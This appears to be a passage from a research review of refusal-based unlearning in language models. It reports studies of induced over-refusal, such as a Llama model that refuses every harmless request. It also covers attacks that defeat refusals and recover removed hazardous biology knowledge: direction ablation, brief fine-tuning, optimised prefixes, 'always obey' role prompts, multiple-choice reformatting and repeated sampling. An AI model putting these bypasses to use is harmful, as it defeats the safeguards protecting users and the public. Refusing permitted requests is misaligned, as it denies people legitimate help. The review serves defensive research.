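On matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, the average was about 1. Frank describes the fall in refusals from 25% to 0% as a move from silence to controlled answers. The fall amounts to only four refusals, and the oldest model had refused only once, so the trend is tentative. The slant scores are also rough, because in a related task a human agreed with only 14 of the 43 replies that the same judge classified as evasive. Still, the newest models clearly answered the questions without becoming neutral about them.

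Other work has also found that refusal and slant are separate. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that abliterated models lose their refusals but keep a bias about Taiwan that depends on the script the question is written in. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that accept images.

This limits what we can learn from counting refusals in a removal test. If a model stops declining questions about a contract but gives a false date, the restriction still works in some form. A test has to check whether the model discloses the protected information.

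### How far dependence varies

The same method can have very different effects in different models. Vectors computed the same way to remove political refusal left safety refusal intact in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model but nearly halved it in a 4-billion-parameter one. A developer therefore cannot assume that two restrictions are independent in one model because they were independent in another, even within the same family.

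The purpose of a refusal also affects whether it survives the removal of safety refusal. An instruction to refuse everything survived better than an instruction to decline harmful requests. Political refusal has its own triggers in several models, but removing it often weakens safety refusal too. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, ablating a safety direction removed some refusals for inability or missing information and left others.

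Refusal-based forgetting may depend more on safety refusal than any of these do, at least when it uses harmful prompts as its reference. Ordinary training can give political refusal a separate mechanism. LUNAR instead moves the activations of questions about forgotten facts toward those of harmful requests, so the restriction initially relies on whatever those activations contribute to refusal. Using questions about imaginary things as the reference instead should reduce this dependence, though probably by different amounts in different models.

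## What the added restriction does to the model's safety behaviour

In the removal tests, researchers disabled one kind of refusal and observed how the others changed. Adding a refusal to enforce forgetting may also change how the model responds to other requests. The model could start to decline harmless requests or stop declining harmful ones. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, produced both effects by changing how they used the refusal vector in unlearning.

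### Training the refusal vector in or out

Dang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a model's activations for harmful instructions from those for harmless ones. They scaled the classifier's weights to length one to get their refusal vector, *v*, which they used in two training procedures.

The first, which they call representational addition, trains the model to shift its activations for the forget set along *v*. As before, $a_0(x)$ is the original activation, $a(x)$ the activation after training, *F* the forget set and *R* the retain set. The loss is

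$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{add}} = \alpha_F\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in F} \lVert a(x) - (a_0(x) + c\,v) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha_R\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R} \lVert a(x) - a_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where *c* sets the size of the shift and the two *α* values weigh forgetting against retention. This is close to LUNAR's loss, with a chosen strength and a vector that does not depend on the forget set.

The second procedure, representational ablation, trains the model to take the vector out of the same activations:

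$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{abl}} = \alpha_F\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in F} \lVert a(x) - (a_0(x) - c\,(v \cdot a_0(x))\,v) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha_R\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R} \lVert a(x) - a_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

With *c* = 1 this would be ordinary ablation, but in the refusal experiments Dang and colleagues set *c* to 40 for Zephyr-7B and 60 for Llama-3-8B. The training target is therefore far past zero, as in Frank's strongest interventions, and the training is closer to reversing the refusal score than to removing it.

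The forget set consisted of biology papers and computer-security material from WMDP, and the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. Neither set contains instructions to a chat model, so any change in how the treated models respond to ordinary or harmful instructions is a side effect of training on other text.

To check that the refusal vector causes the side effect, Dang and colleagues repeated both procedures with a random vector. They prove that such a vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the refusal vector. For a random unit vector *u* in *d* dimensions,

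$$P\big(|u \cdot v| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the two vectors is within 0.05 of zero with a probability of at least 98.8%. The random vector also has to stay the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, the updates conflicted and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%. With a fixed vector it fell to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

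### Refusals before and after

Dang and colleagues gave harmless instructions to the models treated by addition and harmful ones to the models treated by ablation. The table shows how often each model refused, along with its MMLU score as a check on general knowledge.

| Model | Vector | Harmless requests refused after addition | MMLU | Harmful requests refused after ablation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
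| Llama-3-8B | None (untreated) | 3.8% | 63.8% | 98.1% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 4.8% | 62.7% | 98.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 100.0% | 62.5% | 1.9% | 55.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | None (untreated) | 8.6% | 58.4% | 90.3% | 58.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 9.6% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 57.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal | 37.5% | 51.7% | 49.0% | 54.2% |

After training toward the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, so by the usual measures the unlearning succeeded. Researchers normally score MMLU by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the four answer letters, and a model can rank the letters correctly even if it would refuse to answer in words. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU could therefore release a model that refuses harmless instructions.

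The ablation results are harder to interpret because Llama-3-8B lost 8.7 points on MMLU as well as nearly all its refusals of harmful requests. That MMLU drop is far larger than in the models that Arditi and colleagues permanently ablated, so some of the missing refusals may reflect general damage. The random control is also weak here because it shows what happens when training does very little. Activations have almost no component along a random vector, so removing it changes little, and WMDP accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell only from 58.7% to 57.5%. A better control would change the model as much as the refusal vector does.

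The refusal counts are rough too. Dang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 11 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I do not". This method would include helpful replies that contain one of the phrases, miss refusals that use "I cannot" but none of the listed phrases, and count gibberish as compliance. Such errors can't easily explain a rise from 3.8% to 100%, since the same list was used before and after training, but they make the drop to 1.9% a less certain measure of how often the model gave harmful help. The test also used a system prompt that told the model to be safe and to admit when it doesn't know something, which may have increased refusals in a model already pushed toward refusing.

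### Other vectors spread as well

Other behaviours besides refusal also spread beyond the forget set. Dang and colleagues made a vector for truthfulness from true and false answers, and training toward it raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 39.0% to 44.9%. Ablation with the same vector lowered accuracy to 26.1%. With a vector for positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B correctly labelled only 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%. With a vector for Japanese, half of the model's continuations of English passages contained Japanese text, up from none.

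Spillover therefore seems to be a general result of this kind of training, with refusal spreading because it is the vector in use. This weakens the idea that refusal is especially likely to spread, but developers who use refusal to enforce forgetting still face the problem.

Random vectors can also have side effects. In one sentiment test, Mistral-7B trained toward a random vector answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive reviews. The refusal experiments would be more convincing with a second control, such as a model trained toward the truthfulness vector and then tested for refusal. That would show whether the increase in refusal requires the refusal vector or whether other meaningful vectors have some of the same effect.

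### Why LUNAR's reported losses are smaller

LUNAR also shifts activations toward refusal, but Shen and colleagues report that it changes answers to retained questions very little. The choice of retain set probably explains this. LUNAR's retain set contains questions in the same format as the forget set, so the model has to learn which contract or author a question is about. Dang and colleagues contrasted technical text with Wikipedia articles. A detector that responded to anything unlike an encyclopaedia would separate those two sets, but it would also respond to ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe.

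The two methods also constrain activations differently. LUNAR holds the activation of every retained token in place. Dang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a passage before computing the loss, so individual activations could change as long as the average did not. They also trained three matrices, in layers 5 to 7, whereas LUNAR usually changes one matrix between layers 16 and 21.

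The choice of layer may itself affect how much other behaviour changes. Dang and colleagues repeated the truthfulness experiment with Zephyr-7B in later layers. Training toward the vector raised the TruthfulQA score by 5.9 points at layer 7 and 3.0 points at layer 15, and lowered it by 0.6 points at layer 30. Accuracy on WMDP still fell to about 30% at layer 15 and 32% at layer 30. If refusal follows the same pattern, training at a later layer would allow forgetting with less effect on refusal. However, they ran this comparison only for truthfulness, and ablation in later layers lowered MMLU scores more.

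LUNAR's good results also come from narrower tests. High overlap with the correct answers on retained questions shows that the model still answers questions of that kind, but it is little evidence of how the model handles ordinary instructions, such as a request to draft a letter, or harmful requests. LUNAR barely changed scores on general tests, but the Llama-3-8B model that refused everything also did well on MMLU, so good scores on such tests don't rule out excessive refusal. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

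The evidence on ReVa has a similar gap. Gu and colleagues applied it at layers 18 and 25, and the treated model resisted misleading examples in a prompt better than the original, scoring 71.4% against 53.4%. This is a good sign for its general behaviour, but the test doesn't measure how often the model declines ordinary requests or whether it still declines harmful ones.

### Preventing over-refusal

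Over-refusal is a direct cost of refusal-based forgetting, since the model becomes less useful to people who ask about something else. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, make selective refusal an explicit goal. If $A(x)$ is 1 when the model appropriately declines prompt *x* and 0 otherwise, they want

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}[A(x)] \to 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}[A(x)] \to 0$$

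Their method teaches a model that accepts images to decline questions about forgotten people. The model learns from a frozen copy of itself whose prompt states that the information is unavailable. They warn that the model could start declining other questions too, so they also train it on the retain set, using a frozen copy whose prompt contains the correct answer. They sample more retained examples than forgotten ones.

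The safeguard appears to work on similar questions. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the score for written answers rose from 0.545 to 0.582 for retained people, and the score for real celebrities rose from 0.403 to 0.421. Widespread refusal would have lowered both. However, the safeguard covers only the prompts that a developer thinks to include. The two conditions above do not cover harmful requests, for which the refusal rate should stay as high as it was before unlearning.

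### The knowledge remains recoverable

Dang and colleagues found that using the refusal vector did not generally make forgetting more secure, a benefit that might have made the over-refusal acceptable. They attacked the trained Zephyr-7B models in several ways and concluded that the forgotten knowledge can be recovered whichever vector the training used. They acknowledge that both procedures may only mask the knowledge.

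The original model answered 63.9% of the biology questions correctly. Training toward the refusal vector reduced this to 26.2%, and training toward a random vector reduced it to 26.8%. Dang and colleagues then ablated the direction in which the trained model's activations differed from the original's. Accuracy returned to 62.5% with the refusal vector and 62.8% with the random one. Training toward the truthfulness or sentiment vectors was no better at preventing this recovery.

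Other attacks had more varied results, and no vector consistently did better than the others. A small amount of further training on biology text raised accuracy to 44.8% in the refusal-vector model and 59.0% in the random-vector model, while the truthfulness-vector model stayed at 25.3%. An optimised prompt recovered more from the refusal-vector model (41.4%) than from the other two (30.1% and 33.1%), but a similar attack based on computer-security questions recovered almost nothing from the refusal-vector model.

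The ablation attack could make forgetting and safety refusal fail together. Addition training shifts activations along *v*, so the difference between the treated and original models should lie close to *v* at the trained layer. If *v* is the refusal vector, an attacker who removes this difference may also remove much of what makes the model refuse harmful requests. Dang and colleagues measured only how much knowledge the attack recovered, so it is unknown whether safety refusal also failed.

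### Training away refusals in one domain

Unlearning can also be used to remove refusals. A security company, for example, might want a model that answers questions about computer attacks but still declines other harmful requests. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can remove refusals in one domain without affecting other domains.

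They collected prompts that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B refused and used the models' own refusals as the forget set. The training method was NPO (negative preference optimization), which makes a given reply less likely without specifying what should replace it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

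Here *y* is a refusal of prompt *x*, *π* and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the trained and original models, *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the refusal's probability. The loss falls as the refusal becomes less likely than it originally was, and levels off once the refusal is rare.

The team removed refusals about cybersecurity in one experiment and refusals in a broad category they call safety in another, then measured refusal rates in seven domains. The last column shows a repeat of the safety experiment in which training also included examples from the other domains. Each cell gives rounded percentages, with Mistral-7B first and Qwen2.5-7B second.

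| Domain | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 / 93 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 13 | 70 / 55 |
| Safety | 94 / 98 | 64 / 91 | 37 / 18 | 41 / 16 |
| Bias | 97 / 100 | 95 / 95 | 40 / 62 | 57 / 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 97 / 71 | 94 / 83 |
| Medical and legal | 46 / 42 | 40 / 42 | 17 / 33 | 26 / 38 |
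| Privacy | 28 / 32 | 28 / 32 | 10 / 25 | 18 / 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 / 35 | 24 / 25 | 17 / 7 | 33 / 12 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had a fairly limited effect, mainly on safety refusals in Mistral. Removing safety refusals affected nearly every category. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell even further than the targeted safety refusals. Privacy refusals dropped by about two-thirds in Mistral and about a fifth in Qwen. This is some of the most direct evidence that privacy refusals can weaken when safety refusals do, although both models already answered most of the privacy prompts before training.

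Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread "emergent misalignment", a term from earlier research in which models trained on insecure code behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations. Their evidence is narrower, since they measured refusal rates and not malicious intent. Overlap between the categories could also explain some of the spread. GPT-3.5 sorted the safety prompts from several public collections, and a broad safety category may include requests much like those in the other domains. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the drop in bias refusals, because that test consisted of questions about religion.

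The retained examples, which were refusals from the other domains and ordinary harmless requests, only partly limited the spread. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, but bias refusals rose only from 40% to 57%. The team also tried ordinary training on compliant replies instead of NPO. With retained examples, this restored Mistral's bias refusals to 96% but raised cybersecurity refusals to 99%, above the original 67%, so retained examples can add refusals as well as preserve them.

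Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether the spread was predictable by comparing the domains' activations at layer 5 before any training. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to activations for safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with all the other domains. This matches the pattern of damage, but two interventions are too few to establish a reliable predictor. Still, the comparison would take little compute to run before training a new restriction.

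Here too, the loss of safety barely showed in general test scores. After safety refusals were removed, Mistral's MMLU score fell by 1.1 points and Qwen's by 0.2. Mushtaq and colleagues had chosen training checkpoints partly to keep such losses small, but *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) also reports a much smaller loss of general ability than of safety.

### Changes where there is nothing to refuse

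The side effects described so far involve refusal or behaviours that researchers deliberately trained, but the abliterated models also changed on a task with nothing to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, these models and the originals read the same analysts' reports on 60 Warsaw-listed companies over 18 weeks and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall.

The modified Gemma 4 model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen3 model 7.4 points more often. A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions received the same information and the difference persisted in weeks when the market fell. Loss of ability is also unlikely to explain it in Qwen3, which followed the required answer format equally well before and after the modification. None of the models predicted the market successfully, so the additional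 predictions of a rise did not reflect better forecasting.

When asked to state a weakness in their own prediction, both modified models used fewer words of doubt. In Qwen, the rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by only 0.008 in Gemma. The prediction that optimism would increase was registered before the experiment, but the analysis of doubtful language was exploratory.

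These results suggest that the refusal direction also carries something like caution, or overlaps with directions that do. If so, a refusal-based restriction that spreads could alter a model's judgement as well as its willingness to answer. The evidence is limited to one task in Polish and to modified models from a single publisher, which has not fully disclosed its procedure. The study also didn't test a model with an unrelated direction removed, so the shift could come from editing the weights in general. It tested only removal, so it doesn't show whether training a model toward refusal makes it more pessimistic.

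## Attempts to recover forgotten knowledge, and designs that erase as well as refuse

If a model only withholds knowledge, the methods that defeat safety refusal may recover it. Dang and colleagues recovered forgotten biology knowledge by ablation, whichever vector the training had used. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applying adapted versions of known attacks on safety training to Zephyr-7B models treated with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and with refusal training.

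### Unlearning and refusal training under similar attacks

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning a failure if any attack recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by further training on data largely unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. They assume an attacker who can read and change the model's weights and activations (white-box access) and who also has access to the original model or an equivalent. RMU's designers assumed only black-box access, in which users send prompts and read replies, so these tests are harsher than the conditions they designed for.

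For refusal training, the team used DPO. GPT-4 wrote questions from the WMDP texts, and each hazardous question came with a preferred reply $y_+$, one of 80 stock refusals, and a rejected reply $y_-$, the correct answer. With the same symbols as the NPO loss in the previous section, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

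Training can lower this loss by making the refusal more likely or the correct answer less likely, so the treated model learned more than just to refuse. This may be why its multiple-choice accuracy fell almost to chance, while the "I don't know" training that Gu and colleagues tested barely changed accuracy.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The untreated model scored 64.4%, and random guessing would give 25%. Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused in words.

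| Test | What the attacker changes | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answer read from an intermediate layer | Nothing | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Further training on five forget-set examples | Weights | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| One direction removed at each layer | Activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text before the question | Prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
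| Small set of weights deleted | Weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Every attack that intervened in the model or the prompt recovered a good deal of the forgotten knowledge from all three models. Against these attacks, refusal training was always weaker than one unlearning method, NPO, and stronger than the other, RMU. It was the weakest of the three only when the researchers read the answer from an intermediate layer, which suggests that the refusal-trained model still computed many answers and suppressed them in later layers.

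The results of removing directions count against the view that refusal causes the fragility. Removing one direction per layer restored all the accuracy lost under RMU, which does not train the model to refuse, but only about 60% of the accuracy lost by the refusal-trained model.

A likely reason is the form of RMU's edit. Suppose that training adds roughly the same vector *d* to every activation *a* for hazardous text. Ablating the unit vector $\hat{d}$ then gives

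$$(a + d) - \big(\hat{d} \cdot (a + d)\big)\hat{d} = a - (\hat{d} \cdot a)\,\hat{d}$$

Ablating *d* leaves the original activation without its component along *d*, which is small when *d* is random. If RMU had reached its training target exactly, every activation it targeted would be the same vector, and ablation would leave nothing useful. The full recovery suggests that training mostly added the random vector without removing the underlying information. Refusal training optimizes word probabilities and can spread its changes over many directions, so removing one direction per layer would undo less.

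Damage to the models complicates the comparison. Refusal training had lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 49.7%, and NPO had lowered it to 52.1%. Removing the directions lowered the refusal-trained model's score by another 3.0 points and the NPO model's by 6.5, but did not lower the RMU model's. Some of the knowledge that the attack failed to recover from the refusal-trained and NPO models may therefore have been lost through general damage. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper forgetting in NPO, but also note that it reduces general ability.

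Further training gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Training on ten examples from the retain set raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for refusal training and 52.7% for NPO. The retain set excludes the hazardous material by design, so these examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers.

High accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not necessarily make a model useful to an attacker. The unlearning method RMU makes a model produce gibberish on hazardous topics, and the prefixes that best restored multiple-choice accuracy did not always restore the model's ability to converse. Other prefixes did, but the model then often gave wrong answers with too much confidence.

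Moving a restriction from refusal to RMU would therefore not make it sturdier, at least against this attacker. It might still reduce the risk of a common-cause failure, because an attacker can compute the general refusal direction from public prompts, while the directions that restored the knowledge suppressed by RMU came from comparing the model with the original or a substitute for it. Łucki and colleagues used a separate model for each protection, so they show that similar attacks work on each, but not that one attack defeats both in the same model.

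### When an instruction to obey is enough

Most of these attacks require access to the model's weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, audited six unlearning methods mainly by changing the prompt. In one test, they told the model to play an agent that always obeys. This attack needs only black-box access and is also commonly used against safety refusal.

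Their clearest results come from RWKU, a benchmark on well-known real people. The table shows how closely Llama-3-8B's answers overlapped with the correct ones after it was trained to forget 30 of these people. Before this training, the model scored 0.794. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text. DPO in this study steered the model toward invented answers, so $y_+$ here is a fabrication rather than a refusal.

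| Treatment | Ordinary question | Told to obey | Highest score in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| DPO toward invented answers | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.673 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.941 |

The instruction to obey brought the refusal-trained model back to its original level but hardly changed the model trained on invented answers. We would expect this if refusal training mainly taught the model when to decline. A model that has learned to give a false answer can obey the instruction and still give that answer.

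Chen and colleagues conclude that preference-based unlearning, which includes DPO and NPO, resists extraction better than refusal-based unlearning. The table supports this for DPO. NPO is a poor example because it had not lowered the score even on ordinary questions, so there was little to recover. The comparison also uses questions about only ten people. In a second model, Phi-3-mini, none of the treatments reduced the score below its untreated level, so the audit provides little evidence of how well they resist attack in that model.

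Refusal did about as well as the alternatives on TOFU's fictitious authors. After training to forget ten of them, the refusal model scored 0.212 on ordinary questions and 0.317 in the most successful attempt to recover the forgotten facts, while NPO scored 0.264 and 0.304. Chen and colleagues suggest that forgetting worked better here because the developer had the exact data from which the model learned the facts. Facts about real people are scattered across a huge training corpus.

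Repeated sampling was also a serious weakness, because a restriction that holds on one attempt may fail within fifty. When the team drew 50 replies to each RWKU question from the refusal-trained Llama model, the best reply had an average overlap of 0.922 with the correct answer, compared with 0.441 for a typical reply. The DPO model's best replies reached 0.872. However, the sampling settings made the replies unusually varied, and someone who doesn't know the answer would still have to pick out the right one.

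### Methods that do not refuse can fail as badly

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) is a more recent check on whether avoiding refusal makes forgetting secure. Its benchmark, WMDP++, extends WMDP with safe questions on neighbouring topics and attempts to extract the forgotten knowledge. None of the five methods tested trains a model to refuse. They include ELM, which trains a model to respond to a topic as a novice would, and OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with retained data.

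The table shows some of the biology results. The white-box attack optimises text placed before the question, as in Łucki and colleagues' test, while the two black-box attacks use only conversation.

| Model and method | Ordinary questions | White-box attack | Better of two black-box attacks | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untreated | 69.1% | – | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 38% |
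| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 26% |
| Zephyr-7B, untreated | 65.9% | – | – | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 28% |

OrthoGrad failed most severely. Its accuracy on ordinary questions suggests near-complete forgetting, but the white-box attack recovered most of the lost knowledge. The black-box attacks recovered nothing from the same model, so the restriction might hold in a hosted service but fail once someone has the weights. Keeping the weights private is not a reliable defense, though, because with ELM a conversational attack recovered more from Zephyr-7B than the white-box attack did.

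ELM also failed without a purpose-built attack. When Diamant and colleagues placed ordinary school and college biology questions, with their answers, before each hazardous question, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 55.8%. A similar preamble raised accuracy on safe questions about neighbouring topics from 28% to 93%, so ELM had also suppressed, rather than erased, much of the safe knowledge that the model seemed to have lost.

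General damage to the model explains RMU's strong result in Llama-3-8B more simply than careful erasure does. The model also answered safe neighbouring questions at chance, and its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. Such damage leaves an attacker little to recover, but it also makes the model much less useful to ordinary users.

The Zephyr-7B result for RMU is harder to trust. Diamant and colleagues ran an attack from Łucki and colleagues' paper on the same public model, but reached 36.4%, whereas the earlier team had reached 53.9%. The two teams presumably ran the attack differently. A failed attack therefore sets only a lower limit on what someone else could recover, and this applies to every low score in this literature, including those for LUNAR and ReVa.

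The neighbouring questions also have limits. There are only 100 for each subject, a language model wrote them, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. But the drops are too large for sampling error to explain. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the neighbouring biology questions.

### How the form of the question changes the result

After unlearning, a model may no longer answer "When was Stephen King born?" correctly but still choose 1947 from a list. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, call this form-dependent bias. They measured it on facts about real people by comparing the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning. The user in their tests asks plain questions, with no jailbreak or access to the model's internals.

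Refusal training reduced the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, by 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and by only 5% on multiple-choice questions. The training examples were direct questions, so the effect shrank as the test questions became less like them. DPO, used here to train refusal, showed the same pattern.

Methods that suppress text had a related problem. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the answer by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because training makes the token "1947" less likely after text about Stephen King but does not target the letter A, which stands for 1947 in a list of options. The model can therefore still use what it knows to pick the letter. The work on Harry Potter included a test similar to their audit-style ones. A treated model denied that Hogwarts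 had a headmaster but, when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, called him the headmaster of Hogwarts.

Multiple choice also weakens refusal in models that have had no unlearning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares open-ended and four-option versions of WMDP questions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions they usually refused in open form. They were no less accurate on those questions, so they had been refusing to state things they knew.

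Measurements inside Llama suggest that refusing competes with choosing an answer letter. In the open format, the probability of a word that begins a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice format, that probability stayed near zero throughout, and the model's choice of letter was settled between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused. For the same questions with options, it was only about 0.035, close to the value of about 0.03 for harmless prompts.

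The team disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters, to test whether choosing a letter interferes with refusing. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the heads account for only a small part of the lost refusal, and the evidence in Qwen was much weaker. The presence of the instruction to answer with a letter mattered more than whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

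These findings suggest that multiple-choice questions are useful for testing erasure, because asking for a letter can reveal whether a model still knows an answer it otherwise refuses to give. Their scores are a poor measure of whether the model would refuse a user who asked in the ordinary way. Users of a deployed model can also choose how to ask, so they may be able to get around a restriction by changing the format. The same change of format weakened safety refusal in one study and refusal-trained forgetting in the other, which is indirect evidence that methods for bypassing one can also work on the other.

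Ye and colleagues propose targeting a concept itself rather than individual questions about it. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, edits the weights so that the model treats one concept as another. If it treats Stephen King as Donald Trump, for example, the user receives a fluent answer about the wrong person. They report that the effect carries over between formats much better than with earlier methods.

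### Distinguishable Deletion: erase first, then check the reply

Two designs from 2026 treat forgetting and refusing as separate jobs. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that deletion alone makes a model invent answers or produce gibberish, and that refusal alone leaves the knowledge recoverable. They train the model to have no strong preference among possible answers on forgotten topics, and use that lack of preference as the signal to refuse.

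Their measure is called energy. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score $z_v$. With the standard settings, the energy at one position in the reply is

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

High scores give low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a confident answer. High energy suggests that the model has no particular answer available. Training adds the following penalty to ordinary training on the retain set:

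$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{F} \sum_i \max(m_F - E_i,\, 0)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{R} \sum_j \max(E_j - m_R,\, 0)^2$$

The penalty pushes energy above the boundary $m_F$ for the forget set and keeps it below $m_R$ for the retain set. Yang and colleagues compute both boundaries from the original model. At each position, they sort the tokens by score, then use the top half to compute $m_R$ for retained text and the bottom half to compute $m_F$ for text to be forgotten.

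A vocabulary of four tokens can illustrate the calculation. If the original scores are 10, 2, 1 and 0, the energy of the top half is −10.0 and that of the bottom half is −1.3. We place the refusal threshold halfway between these two boundaries, at about −5.7. If training flattens all four scores for a forgotten question to 0, the energy becomes −1.4, which is above the threshold, so the system refuses. In the real method, the threshold is an average over both datasets, and the score for a whole reply is the average of its five highest energies.

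The example also shows a weakness in using energy to measure knowledge. Subtracting 10 from every original score gives 0, −8, −9 and −10. The energy rises to almost zero, well past the boundary for forgetting, but the probabilities do not change, so the same answer is still the most likely. A model could in principle satisfy the penalty without forgetting anything.

The results suggest that the treatment did not mainly shift all the scores uniformly, which would have changed neither the probabilities nor the choice of letter. The treated Llama-3.2-3B model gave the correct answers about forgotten TOFU authors an average probability of only 0.003. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, and its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 52.6%.

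When the energy of a reply exceeds the threshold, the system replaces the reply with a prepared refusal that mentions the subject of the question. This refusal does not depend on the model's internal refusal mechanism, so ablating the refusal direction would not directly disable the check. However, someone who runs the model on their own computer could leave the check out, and then only the deletion would protect the knowledge.

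Yang and colleagues tested the method's robustness by translating the questions into French, adding two known jailbreak prompts, and retraining the model on the forgotten data for one pass. For 20 forgotten authors, overlap with the true answers rose from 0.065 to 0.079 in French, 0.075 with the jailbreaks and 0.106 after retraining. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they also compared the method with systems that only detect and refuse. Detection stayed at 100% under attack, while the rate for a simple instruction to refuse fell from 72% to 49%.

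Retraining brought back more of the *Harry Potter* books. The next table gives scores out of 100 for word-for-word recall and for knowledge of the contents.

| Treatment | Word for word, before and after retraining | Contents, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable Deletion | 0 → 13.2 | 0 → 15.7 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0 → 28.4 | 0 → 30.1 |
| RMU | 5.4 → 41.7 | 18.7 → 36.2 |
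| NPO | 10.4 → 68.6 | 12.9 → 46.1 |

The untreated model had scored 99.6 and 58.3. The new method resisted retraining best, but the model still regained some of the books' content. The retraining used the forgotten text itself and may have taught parts of it afresh, so it is unclear how much was recovered. Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by also training on unrelated material.

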